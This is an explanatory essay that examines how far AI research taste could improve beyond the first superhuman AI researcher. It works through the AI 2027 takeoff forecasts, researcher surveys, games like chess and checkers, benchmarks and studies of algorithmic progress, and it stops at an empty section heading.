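# How far research taste could improve beyond the first superhuman AI researcher

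## What gap is meant, and where does the question come from?

AI companies employ researchers to find better ways of building AI systems, and several are now trying to have AI systems do that work. Forecasts of what would follow usually focus on the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), an AI that does the job of the best human AI researcher, but faster and cheaply enough to run in many copies. This definition compares the AI only with people, so it leaves open how good a researcher can get. The first SAR might be close to the best possible researcher, in which case further self-improvement would soon reach a limit, or it might be a beginner compared with later systems.

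Research taste is skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and drawing correct conclusions from them, as distinct from skill at carrying them out. Suppose two teams have equally good programmers and the same number of chips, enough for ten training runs each this month. Both want a language model that learns more from the same text. The first team tries a different plausible tweak in each run and adopts the fourth, which gave a one per cent gain. That gain was luck and would have disappeared if the team had repeated the run from a different random starting point. The second team uses three runs to find out why the model learns slowly, then drops most of the tweaks because they address a problem the model does not have. It uses its remaining runs to test one change at two model sizes and repeat the result, and ends the month with an improvement that still works in the next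 full-sized model. If the first team would need three months to get equally far, the second team's taste is three times as good.

### Software progress and the progress multiplier

AI improves partly through hardware and partly through software. "Software" here means the algorithms, data and methods that turn computing power into capability. Forecasters measure progress from both on one scale, called effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. If a company learns to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the computing power, its effective compute rises by an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten, with no change in its hardware.

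The progress multiplier measures how much AI help speeds up software progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) define it in *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, their scenario about a fictional company called OpenBrain that automates its own research. The definition compares two versions of the leading AI company, one that uses AIs to speed up its work on algorithms and one that may not. Neither adds much computing power. If the version without AI help needs five weeks to make the progress that the other makes in one, the multiplier is 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland fix human staffing at OpenBrain's projected level, because otherwise a company could raise its multiplier by dismissing people. The multiplier covers only software, and they estimate that about half of current AI progress comes from growth in training compute, so a large multiplier speeds up AI progress as a whole by roughly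 half as much. Their forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, later renamed the quantity "uplift".

### The milestones of the AI 2027 forecast

Kokotajlo and Lifland describe the road from automated coding to superintelligence by four milestones and guess a multiplier for each.

| Milestone | What the system does | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Matches the company's best coder on the coding in AI research, at 30 times the speed, in 30 times as many copies as the company has researchers, on 5% of its computing power | 5 |
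| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | Does the same for the whole of AI research, including the choice of experiments | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | Leads the best human researcher by twice the distance between the best and the median researcher at the company, with the same advantage in speed and numbers | 250 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Leads the best human professional by twice the distance between the best and the median professional, at every cognitive task | 2,000 |

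Kokotajlo and Lifland apply "twice" to distances on a logarithmic scale of skill, where equal distances stand for equal ratios. In their small survey of company researchers, the median answer was that better taste alone would make a company staffed entirely by its best people progress 3.25 times as fast as one staffed by median people. A SIAR is twice that median-to-best distance above the best human, so its taste is 3.25 × 3.25, or a little over ten, times as good, and it would need about a tenth of the experimental resources to make the same progress. Its multiplier is therefore 25 × 10, or 250. For superintelligence, they added a further distance 1.25 times as long as the SIAR's lead over the best human, which would multiply 250 by about 18. They reduced the 18 to 8 because they expect returns to fall as software improves, which gives 2,000.

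Nobody has measured any of these multipliers. Kokotajlo and Lifland call the multiplier of 5 "just a guess". For the superhuman AI researcher, they tried three methods, which gave 417, 26 and 24, and they discarded the 417 because it felt too high. In December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement, and they now direct readers to a newer model.

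### The passage that poses the question

Kokotajlo and Lifland discuss what lies beyond the SIAR late in their forecast, in reply to the objection that the progress multiplier has to level off somewhere and might do so below 1,000. They agree that it must level off, but admit that they put little effort into estimating where, since their story would go much the same with a plateau at 1,000.

They then give their reasons for guessing high. Human researchers differ so widely in taste, with no visible bunching at the top, that a vastly larger human population would probably contain someone about ten times better than today's best. That person would roughly match a SIAR. But all possible humans make up a tiny region of all possible minds. An army of SIARs could vary things that differ little from one human to the next, such as brain size, the core learning algorithm and the basic architecture.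 Kokotajlo and Lifland conclude that there should be a further gap between the taste of a SIAR and what an intelligence explosion could eventually reach. (An intelligence explosion is a run of self-improvement in which AIs rapidly build better AIs, which then take over the work.)

They propose estimating the size of this further gap by looking at the brain's inefficiencies and asking how much better AI could do on each. They think some architectures are probably much more efficient than neural networks, and some learning algorithms much more efficient than the brain's, but they give no figures. They concede that "this sort of thing is hard to reason about" and compare themselves to a caveman who wades into the ocean until he is out of his depth and then wonders how deep it gets miles from shore.

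This argument does little to show how large the gap is. The best of all possible minds must be at least as good as the best human, but it could be only slightly better, or so rare that no feasible search would find it. The brain's inefficiencies also matter here only if they limit judgement about experiments, because a brain that ran faster but judged no better would pick the same experiments sooner.

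Elsewhere in the forecast, the two authors estimate that AIs at the limits of intelligence could beat the top humans at experiment selection by a factor of at least 1,000. They think so because they see no sharp diminishing returns at the top of the human range and know of no reason to think that humans are near the limits of general intelligence. Both reasons are much better support for a limit above the human range than for the specific figure of 1,000. A factor of 1,000 is almost six median-to-top jumps, two of which lead to the SIAR and nearly four beyond it.

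The SAR is the better starting point for measuring the gap because its taste equals that of an existing person, while nobody has yet seen a researcher reach the SIAR's level. The gap at issue therefore runs from the SAR to the ceiling, with the SIAR two jumps above the SAR.

### Three ceilings

People who argue about "the ceiling" may mean any of three things, and a high value for one does not guarantee a high value for the others.

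The ceiling on research taste is the most progress any researcher could make with a given amount of experimentation. Kokotajlo and Lifland's factor of 1,000 applies to this ceiling.

Software efficiency has its own ceiling, called the effective limits of software, which is the most capability that any software could get out of a fixed amount of computing power. At that point, even a perfect researcher could not make software more efficient. Modellers disagree by eight orders of magnitude about where the ceiling is. GATE, an economic model by the research institute Epoch AI, lets software become at most 10,000 times as efficient as it was in 2025 by default. The default limit in Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model is a trillion-fold improvement. Kokotajlo and Lifland consider GATE's figure far too low.

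Part of the disagreement comes from how people measure the gap. One measure is how much less computing power new algorithms need to match an old system. Another is how much more the old algorithms would need to match a new one. The second number can be far larger, and it may be infinite if the old algorithms could never do so. Kokotajlo and Lifland compare this to the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, who would not catch up with the best chess engines even if he studied for billions of years.

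Finally, the progress multiplier measures speed, which depends on taste but also on how many AIs are at work, how fast they run and how many experiments the chips allow. Because it compares AIs with unaided humans, it also becomes hard to interpret at high values. In *AI 2027* it climbs to 1,000,000 by 2035. Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that AIs may eventually make discoveries that human civilisation never could have made, just as chimpanzees could never have made ours, and for those discoveries the multiplier is infinite. They suggest reading the million as a loose average over fields where the multiplier is 1,000 and fields where it is much higher or infinite. We can learn very little from such an average about how well an AI chooses experiments.

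The limit on research taste is separate from the limit on software efficiency. Suppose that unaided humans could raise software efficiency tenfold every year without slowing down. If efficiency could rise at most 10,000-fold, they would reach the limit in four years, and a company with a multiplier of 250 would reach it in about six days. After that, better taste would be of no use to the company, however much taste could still improve. If the limit were a trillionfold, the same company would take two and a half weeks to reach it.

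Kokotajlo and Lifland answer a question about the multiplier with an argument about taste. They assume that a researcher who picks experiments N times as valuable makes progress N times as fast. If that is right, they can infer the multiplier from taste as long as the software still has room to improve.

### Why taste, and not coding or speed

Improvements in the other parts of research stop helping sooner than improvements in taste do. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that superhuman coders would make coding about 100 times faster but research as a whole only 5 times faster, because experiments still have to run and somebody still has to think about the results. The fivefold gain comes largely from using chips better. The company can temporarily give all its chips to its most promising project, run smaller experiments, catch bugs before launch and stop a run as soon as its outcome is clear.

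Once coding is automated, experiment compute, the computing power available for testing research ideas, becomes the scarce input. If a company then replaces every researcher with a digital copy that works 30 times faster, each copy has a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of its own working time. Extrapolating from informal polls, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that this shortage would limit the copies to 22% of their potential pace, so progress would speed up about 7 times instead of 30. (The formula in their footnote actually gives 26%, or nearly 8 times, a small difference given the other uncertainties.) Running 30 times as many copies would multiply progress by another factor of 3, so the company would make about 21 times the progress with 900 times the labour.

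If the company now raises every copy to the level of its best researcher, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that the multiplier grows by a further factor of 2.5, with no extra chips. The copies will share blind spots, which reduces the total by perhaps half and leaves a multiplier of about 26. In this calculation, adding labour already brings steeply diminishing returns. Nobody has shown that the same is true of improving skill, so Kokotajlo and Lifland treat improvement in taste above the human range as the thing to forecast.

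Better taste could also speed up research beyond the limit that Amdahl's law sets on doing the same work faster. If implementing experiments takes half of researchers' time and nothing speeds it up, doing everything else faster can at most double the speed of research. But an AI that implemented experiments no faster than people do could still more than double the rate of progress by choosing much better experiments, because each one would yield more.

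Some critics argue that experiment compute matters far more to software progress than the quality of the researchers who use it. If they are right, an AI could be much more skilled than the SAR and still add little to progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply by citing their survey and the very large pay packages that AI companies give their top researchers, which would be odd if the researcher made little difference. Pay is weak evidence for the importance of taste in particular, since it also rewards engineering skill and knowledge of a rival's methods.

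### How near a SAR is now

In *AI 2027* the SAR arrives in August 2027. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic claims to have one yet, and most of the evidence on the remaining distance is self-reported. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, announced an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published on 18 November, estimated that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks. At Anthropic, the company's model Claude "leads" 26% of AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, according to Raj, in *AI is now building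 AI*. This means that Claude does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises; it does not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured. An outside test was less encouraging. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, found that agents asked to invent a training method achieved at most 15% of the gain from a recent human invention. Taste appears to lag behind execution. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI's pre-training researchers credited people with every central idea they named for GPT-6 Astra, the company's September model, but for its November successor they described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Some of their colleagues complained that the agents still lack research taste, and one researcher had no confidence that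 humans would keep their lead in ideas for long.

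## Are the best human researchers close to the limit of research taste?

A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) has the research taste of the best human researcher. If that person is already close to the limit, AI systems could still become faster and more numerous, but they could not choose experiments much better than the best human does. Nobody can observe the limit, so Kokotajlo and Lifland look for signs of it in the differences between people. If the limit were only slightly above the best researchers, one would expect them to be barely ahead of the very good ones, just as good students bunch together just below full marks on an easy exam.

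### What researchers say about their colleagues

Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland surveyed eight friends who were current or former researchers or engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They asked how much faster research would go if everyone in the company were as good as its best person than if everyone were as good as its median person. Before seeing the replies, they had guessed a factor of 4. The median reply was 6.25. For taste alone it was 3.25, which they later used to calculate the SIAR's multiplier. If the factors multiply, coding and all other skills account for the remaining factor of 1.9.

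None of the eight had seen a company staffed entirely by people as good as its best researcher, so they had to imagine one, and they may have imagined different things. "The best" could mean one outstanding person or the best person in each speciality, and the second would make for a considerably stronger company.

The AI Futures Project has since presented a mathematical model in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). One of its main parameters is how much more value top researchers get from each experiment they select than median researchers do. In the model, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher. On a normal distribution (a bell curve), the 99.9th percentile is 3.1 standard deviations above the median, so each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.5.

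The project also has answers from 12 people that help test whether gains in taste flatten near the top. If the best researchers were close to the limit, a standard deviation near the top would add less taste than one lower down. The modellers divided the gain per standard deviation between the 90th percentile and the top by the gain per standard deviation between the median and the top. A ratio well below 1 would suggest flattening. The median ratio was 1.01 if the top person is the best of 1,000 researchers and 0.95 if the top person is the best of 100, so the respondents saw almost no flattening. One of the modellers told readers to treat these results with great caution, which is warranted because they rest on 12 people's guesses about an imagined scale.

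Both forecasts measure research taste in median-to-top jumps, where one jump is the distance from the median researcher to the best one. This conveniently lets people describe a level nobody has reached in terms of a difference they see among colleagues. But errors in the estimated size of a jump compound over several jumps. If a jump multiplies taste by 2 instead of 3.25, the SIAR's two jumps above the best human multiply it by only 4, and the thousandfold lead that Kokotajlo and Lifland expect at the limits of intelligence takes ten jumps instead of six.

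### From the human range to the ceiling

The surveys cover only the human range, so Kokotajlo and Lifland have to extrapolate to estimate the ceiling on research taste.

Kokotajlo and Lifland note that the median researcher at a leading AI company probably has at least 3 times, and possibly 10 times, the taste of the median AI researcher worldwide. The average person could hardly do AI research at all. A few people therefore stand far above everyone else (a heavy tail), and the pattern shows no sign of a limit. They then apply Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. A pyramid that has stood for millennia, for example, will probably stand for millennia more. By analogy, the unseen part of the range of human ability should be about as long as the part we can see. The best possible human could then be about as far above today's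 geniuses as those geniuses are above their more ordinary peers. This is the basis for their tenfold better researcher, whom a thousand or a million Earths might produce.

Kokotajlo and Lifland call this reasoning hand-wavy. They claim with confidence only that the limit of research taste is probably not exactly at the highest level measured so far. This is hard to dispute, since it would be a strange coincidence if the best researcher alive in 2025 were the best possible.

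The stronger conclusion has two weaknesses. One is that the length of "the part we can see" depends on the starting point. It is a factor of 3.25 if we start from the median researcher at a leading company, and between 10 and 33 if we start from the median AI researcher in the world. It has no sensible value if we start from the average person, who could not do the work. The factor of ten fits the second of these (3 × 3.25 is 9.75), but the argument gives no reason to choose that starting point.

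The analogy with time is also weak. Lindy's Law works for a pile of leaves because we come across it at an arbitrary moment in its life, when it is as likely to be in the first half as in the second. But the best researcher in the world is the highest of a very large number of draws, not an arbitrary one. Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record, stood 2.72 metres, about a metre above an ordinary man, yet few people would infer that a larger human population would include men of 3.7 metres. The AI Futures Project applies Lindy's Law more cautiously in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, where it is a reason to extrapolate a benchmark trend for a few years but to distrust the same trend over thirty.

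### Would a million Earths produce a researcher ten times better?

The claim about many Earths can be checked against the AI Futures Project's later numbers. Neither Kokotajlo and Lifland nor the project published the calculation below.

Suppose the logarithm of research taste follows a normal distribution, with taste increasing by a factor of 3.7 for every 3.1 standard deviations. The best of N people will typically be near the level that only one person in N exceeds. The best of a million times as many people will be near a level a million times rarer, and the distance between the two levels gives the gain in taste. This gain depends on how many people are effectively competing to be the best researcher today, which could be the staff of one company, everyone in the field, or all of humanity.

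| People competing today | Best of them, in standard deviations above the median | Gain from 1,000 Earths | Gain from 1,000,000 Earths | Earths needed for a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 2.0 times | 3.4 times | 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| 1 million | 4.8 | 1.7 times | 2.6 times | 10¹⁸ |
| 8 billion | 6.3 | 1.5 times | 2.2 times | 5 × 10²¹ |

So a million Earths would produce someone two or three times better than today's best, far short of ten times. The gain is small because the tail of a normal distribution thins out increasingly fast. People two standard deviations above the median are seven times rarer than people one standard deviation above it, while people at seven are about 770 times rarer than people at six, yet each step multiplies taste by the same 1.5. Even on very generous assumptions, where the 3.7-fold gap is between the median and the best of only 100 people and those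 100 are the whole field, a million Earths would produce someone about six times better than today's best.

The claim would hold if research taste followed a power-law distribution, as the sizes of cities and fortunes do. In such a distribution, the number of people above a given level falls by a fixed factor each time the level doubles. With an exponent of 6, people with ten times the taste are a million (10⁶) times rarer, so a million Earths would produce one researcher with ten times the taste of today's best. For a thousand Earths to be enough, the exponent would have to be 3.

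The limited evidence favours the normal distribution over a power law. If taste followed a power law, each further standard deviation would add more taste than the one before, and the 12-person survey should have given a ratio of about 1.3, whatever the exponent. It gave 1.01 or 0.95. Twelve people's guesses cannot rule out a power law, but anyone relying on one needs a reason for it.

This matters because Kokotajlo and Lifland liken the SIAR to the best researcher of that larger humanity. On the later numbers, a SIAR is 9.3 standard deviations above the median company researcher. Fewer than one person in 10²⁰ would be that good, and only about 10¹¹ people have ever lived. So a SIAR would have to be better than any researcher we could expect from a realistic number of human births.

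The calculation does not show that taste has an upper limit. A normal distribution has no upper end, and a level of taste may be rare only because the right genes seldom occur together by chance, which would not stop someone from deliberately building a mind with that level. But the calculation does remove a reason for thinking that a SIAR is only a modest step beyond people. The case for that view has to rest on what AI developers can change that human reproduction cannot.

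One reader raised a similar doubt in the comments under *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. The reader calculated that someone nine standard deviations above the median would have research ideas 3.7^(9/3), or about 50, times better than the median researcher's, and said they had no idea whether this was true. (Dividing by 3.1 instead of the rounded 3 gives 45.) A SIAR is almost exactly nine standard deviations above the median, so the doubt applies to the milestone itself. One of the modellers replied that the formula is a good approximation around the human range, but that the full model includes limits on taste, so taste grows more slowly than the formula at high levels. The reply is reasonable, but the question remains open because human data can't show what the curve looks like beyond the human range.

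The curve could also bend upwards. Today's best researcher competes with many others who are nearly as good, and they will already have found most of the ideas that are easy for someone at that level. The first AI clearly better than all of them would have no such competition, so it might easily find many ideas that were nearly impossible for anyone before it to find. If this effect is real, the best human researcher should already be somewhat further ahead of the tenth best than the bell curve predicts. The flat result of the 12-person survey gives no sign of this, but its categories are too coarse to separate the best from the tenth best.

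### Does the spread measure taste?

The surveys are very small, with 8 and 12 respondents, and the eight were friends of two forecasters who already expected a large effect. They may well share the forecasters' expectations of rapid progress and views about exceptional individuals. However, the median answer in that survey was higher than the forecasters' own guess, so the respondents were not simply repeating what they had been told. The later model also uses a similar figure for taste, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the same small group of forecasters produced both numbers.

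People mostly judge colleagues by results, which depend on luck, credit and resources as well as taste, and a larger sample would not fix this. Suppose half of the variation in track records, on a logarithmic scale, comes from taste and half from luck. A researcher whose record is 3.7 times as good as the median has then probably been lucky as well as skilled, and the best estimate of their taste is the square root of 3.7, or 1.9 times the median. Success also brings more chips and better collaborators, which lead to more success.

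Public measures of output also reflect more than taste. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) includes the h-index of researchers in five branches of AI. A researcher has an h-index of 10 if 10 of their papers have at least 10 citations each. The median is around 10 in all five branches, and only a few people reach 50 or more. This gap is consistent with a top researcher being several times better than the median, but it is weak evidence about taste because the h-index also rises with career length, research group size and the number of papers on which a senior person's name appears.

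The survey respondents have an advantage over a citation count because they have watched their colleagues choose projects and may correct for luck. How far to trust their judgements depends partly on whether experts agree. Anthropic had experienced researchers score proposals for AI safety research, to build a test of research judgement for AI models. When another researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, the preferences agreed 83% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance, though this check was possible for only 50 of the 92 pairs. The researchers evidently share a standard, but they could still be wrong about which proposals would succeed, because the agreement rate only compares their opinions with each other.

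Hiring could also make a distribution look heavy-tailed when it is not. Companies turn away most applicants, so their weakest researchers are not far below the median, while nothing limits how far above it the strongest can be. Kokotajlo and Lifland see this pattern in salaries, where the lowest is much closer to the median than the highest is. They say they ignored the effect for lack of time. If a company hires only people well above the middle of a bell curve, most of its researchers will be just above the cutoff and a few will be far above it. Within the company, this looks like a heavy tail, but further out the number of people still falls as fast as in any bell curve.

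Luck and credit make the spread in taste look larger than it is, while hiring probably makes it look smaller, since the people at the bottom never enter the sample. There is no good way to tell which effect is stronger. A true median-to-top jump anywhere between 2 and 5 fits what people have reported. Compounded over the six or so jumps that supposedly lead to the ceiling, that range gives a total factor of anywhere from 64 to about 16,000. The surveys therefore can't be used to estimate the height of the ceiling, even if they are roughly right about people.

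### Games and forecasting, where the ceiling is better known

We can also test the inference on skills where machines have already passed the best humans, or where perfect play is known.

Checkers is the clearest case where a Lindy-style argument fails. The American mathematician Marion Tinsley dominated the game for four decades and lost only a handful of serious games. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta proved that checkers is a draw if neither side makes a mistake, so even a perfect player cannot beat an opponent who makes none. Tinsley made so few that there was almost no room above him. Someone using a Lindy-style argument would have wrongly expected a far larger humanity to contain a player as far above Tinsley as he was above ordinary masters, because they would have used his lead over his rivals to estimate how much better a player could be.

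The same argument would have given too low an estimate in chess. Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which a 400-point lead means the stronger player should score ten points for each point the weaker one scores. A typical grandmaster is rated about 2,500, and Magnus Carlsen's peak of 2,882 is the highest rating any person has reached, so the median-to-top jump among grandmasters is about 380 points. The best chess engines are rated roughly 3,600 on the lists kept by computer-chess testers, or 720 points above Carlsen's peak. That is almost two jumps, about the distance that separates a SIAR from the best human researcher. The comparison is rough because engine ratings come from games against other engines.

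Chess engines may now be near the highest strength that game results can measure. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who studies chess ratings, extrapolated from the size of players' errors to estimate that perfect play would rate around 3,600 on the human scale. Engines are rated on a different scale, so this estimate doesn't show that they play perfectly. But top engines nearly always draw against each other from the normal starting position, so tournament organisers choose lopsided openings to get decisive games. This suggests that the best human player was about two jumps below the limit, and that engines have closed most of that gap.

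Go falls between the two. In the weeks around New Year 2017, a version of DeepMind's AlphaGo won 60 online games against leading professionals and lost none. A year later, the Chinese program Fine Art beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, after giving him a head start of two stones. Traditionally, a head start of two or three stones represents the gap between the lowest and highest professional grades. The known room for improvement above the best human is therefore about as large as that gap, as Lindy's Law would have predicted.

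These results show that the spread among people is a poor guide, and can mislead in either direction. They are also weaker evidence about taste than they seem, because engines win partly by examining far more positions than people can. Research taste is progress per experiment, so its nearest equivalent in chess is playing strength per position examined. By that measure, people kept their lead for much longer. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second, while Kasparov could consider only a few. Twelve years later, a chess program on a mobile phone won a tournament in Buenos Aires with 9.5 points out of 10 while examining fewer than 20,000 positions a second. Its programmers had made up for a search about 10,000 times slower than Deep Blue's by making the program better at judging which positions to examine.

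In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind trained a neural network to choose chess moves without looking ahead. It reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster strength but not clearly above the best humans. So an engine can lead the best humans by two jumps in overall strength but by much less in judgement. If research is similar, AIs could surpass human researchers by a wide margin because they run more experiments, even if their taste is only a little better than the best person's.

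Forecasting shows a different kind of limit. Forecasters often measure their errors by squaring the difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a perfect forecaster, who knows everything that can be known, says 70% and has an average error of 0.21. A less able forecaster who says 60% has an average error of 0.22. The perfect forecaster's error is less than 5% lower because the rest of the error comes from chance.

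Experiments in AI are also noisy, and Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how much this limits prediction in *TasteVal*, a benchmark of research taste. They gave AI models descriptions of 1,173 experiments, together with earlier results from the same projects, and had the models predict each experiment's score. Predicting that each score will equal the previous one gives an error of 0.608 on their scale. To find out how much error was unavoidable, they repeated 24 experiments nine times each with different random starting points, and concluded that even a perfect predictor would have an error of at least 0.211. A perfect predictor would therefore cut the error by a factor of less than three, and models have already closed about half the gap between 0.608 and 0.211.

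However, noise restricts researchers less than tournament forecasters, because researchers choose their own questions instead of answering the organisers'. They can repeat a run, look for effects large enough to stand out from the noise, or drop a question that no feasible experiment could answer. The limit on predicting results therefore applies to only one part of taste, and not to choosing experiments.

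Research also lacks the cap on results that kept Tinsley so close to perfection in checkers, where a player cannot do better than win and cannot force a win against perfect defence. A training method can keep getting better or needing less compute until software reaches its effective limits. That makes research more like chess measured by playing strength per position examined, where results may level off while the number of positions needed to achieve them keeps falling.

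Jaffe and Sherburn provide the most direct comparison so far between AI models and human researchers. They recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and NVIDIA. The experts and the models worked on the same eight research problems, each with a single chip for up to 40 hours. The same AI coder ran all the experiments, so neither resources nor programming skill could explain the differences. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each problem (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

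This shows that at least one group of able researchers was not at the limit, but the best researchers in the world may still be. On average, only three experts attempted each problem. On the AI Futures Project's curve, the best of three typical researchers would have about 1.4 times the median taste, and someone at the 99.9th percentile would have 2.6 times as much as that, which would put them slightly ahead of the model. This comparison is rough, because the experts may not have been typical and the best of three attempts is partly due to luck. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose problems on which the best achievable score is far above what experts reach, so the room for improvement in their benchmark is partly a result of its design.

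## How much faster could research go if experiments were chosen and read better?

Differences between people are a poor guide to how good research taste could get. Another approach is to ask how much each part of taste could improve. A researcher has to think of experiments, choose which ones are worth the computing power, and work out what the results mean. Better ideas give the researcher better experiments to choose from, and better judgement improves the choice even when the list stays the same. A researcher who interprets results well also learns more from each experiment, and so understands the problem better when planning the next ones.

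Kokotajlo and Lifland use "experiment selection" for all three activities and contrast it with implementation, which means coding, running and monitoring the experiments. Their figure of at least 1,000 for the room for improvement above the top humans covers all three activities together and excludes gains from faster coding. They don't estimate how much each activity contributes, but a simple model suggests that picking experiments from a list could account for only a small part of the total.

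### Picking from a list

*Pseudocode for the model* describes a small simulation of the research process that Lifland wrote in early 2024. It starts with a pool of 10,000 possible experiments. Each has a value, which is the factor by which it would improve the efficiency of algorithms, and a duration for each stage of the work, from design to analysis. The program draws these numbers from lognormal distributions, so most experiments are worth little and a few are worth a great deal. Ten teams work through the pool, each working on up to three experiments at once. A team with taste T draws T experiments at random and runs the one with the highest value for the working time it needs, so a team with a taste of 1 chooses at random.

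Lifland never finished the model, and giving the teams different levels of taste is still on the to-do list in his notes. The ranking leaves out how long an experiment occupies the chips, which matters more than working time once coding is automated. The teams also see the true value of every experiment they draw, so taste in this model is only the number of options a team considers.

The following example uses invented inputs to show the effect of errors of judgement. A researcher has 1,000 candidate experiments that cost the same and can run only one. Their values are lognormal with spread s, the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of value. An experiment one standard deviation above the median is worth 2.7 times as much as the median experiment if s is 1, and 7.4 times as much if s is 2. The researcher forecasts the value of every candidate and runs the one with the highest forecast.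 The correlation between the forecasts and the logarithms of the true values is c, which is 0 for guesswork and 1 for perfect foresight.

The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is typically 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The winning forecast is therefore that far above average, but forecasts are only partly right, so the logarithm of the experiment's true value is on average only 3.24 × c × s above the median. The remaining uncertainty has a variance of (1 − c²)s², and half of that goes on top when we convert to an average value. An experiment picked at random is worth exp(s²/2) times the median on average. Dividing one by the other gives the gain over random choice:

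gain ≈ exp(3.24cs − c²s²/2)

| Accuracy of forecasts (c) | Gain if s = 1 | Gain if s = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.5 times | 5.8 times |
| 0.6 | 5.8 times | 24 times |
| 1 | 15 times | 90 times |

These are typical gains. When the spread is large, the average gain is somewhat higher (about 120 instead of 90 in the last case) because a few lists happen to contain an extraordinary idea.

Accuracy and spread enter the formula only as a product, so good judgement helps more in a field where ideas differ more in value. It would gain nothing if all the ideas were equally good or if nobody could predict results. Someone who picks at random from N candidates has a one in N chance of choosing the best, and so gets at least 1/N of the best value on average. Perfect choice can therefore be at most N times as good as random choice, and it gets close to that limit only if one idea has nearly all the value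 on the list.

The best human researcher is already much better than random, which leaves less room for improvement. If the spread s is 1 and the median researcher's forecasts have a correlation of 0.2 with the truth, the best researcher's forecasts need a correlation of 0.62 to make them 3.25 times better, as in Kokotajlo and Lifland's survey. Perfect foresight would then be 2.5 times better than the best human, which is less than one more median-to-top jump. If s is 2, the same gap between the median and best researchers corresponds to correlations of 0.1 and 0.31, and perfect foresight is about 14 times better than the best human. That is slightly over two jumps, just enough for a SIAR but far short of 1,000.

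Choosing from a longer list of ideas helps surprisingly little. With a spread of 2, a researcher with perfect foresight would need more than ten million ideas of the same average quality to do 1,000 times better than the best human choosing from 1,000 ideas. With a spread of 1, they would need more than 10¹⁹. If the ceiling is anywhere near 1,000, most of the gain has to come from better ideas or from learning more per experiment.

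### How unequal are research ideas?

Nobody has measured the spread for the ideas AI researchers consider, but the history of language models gives a clue. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to work out which inventions made training more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements from a small language model, individually and together, and measured how much more computing power it needed to reach the same performance. They also trained old and new designs at a range of sizes to see whether the advantage of the new ones grew with size.

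Two inventions account for most of the progress. When extrapolated to the computing power of 2023, the improvements studied made training 3,360 times more efficient. Replacing the LSTM, an older type of neural network, with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, contributed a factor of 352. A better rule for dividing computing power between larger models and more training text contributed a factor of 3.7, and everything else together contributed 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer accounts for 72% of the gain, and the two inventions together for 88%. Most of the other improvements contributed less than a factor of 1.5 each, and matching the transformer would take more than fourteen of that size.

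The best of the eight or so improvements in this comparison was worth fourteen typical ones, which would imply a spread of a little under 2 if they were a fair sample of research ideas. But the list contains only ideas that worked, and adding the failures would make ideas look more unequal. On the other hand, the transformer came from several years of experiments by many people, so no single experiment was worth anything like a factor of 352. The estimate is good enough to rule out all ideas being about equally good, but it is too imprecise to show whether perfect choice would be worth 15 times random choice or 90.

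The transformer's advantage over the LSTM also depends on scale. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach an easy performance target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They estimate the advantage at about 77 times for the larger models of 2017. A small test would have shown that the transformer was useful but not how important it was, and Gundlach and colleagues warn that some ideas may do harm at small scale and help only at large scale. Small experiments are therefore an unreliable guide to the ideas that matter most. A researcher who could predict which modest results would grow with scale could expect large gains, but there is reason to doubt that those gains would come without more hardware, since Gundlach and colleagues put the total gain at small scale below 100 times.

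The figure of 352 is an extrapolation, because the study's largest transformer had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that a network learns), while leading models in 2023 had many billions. The two main inventions still accounted for most of the gain when the researchers raised or lowered the assumed difference in scaling by a quarter. But they ran no experiments on training data, which may have improved a great deal, and the study leaves out reinforcement learning and everything after 2023.

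### Better ideas and better conclusions

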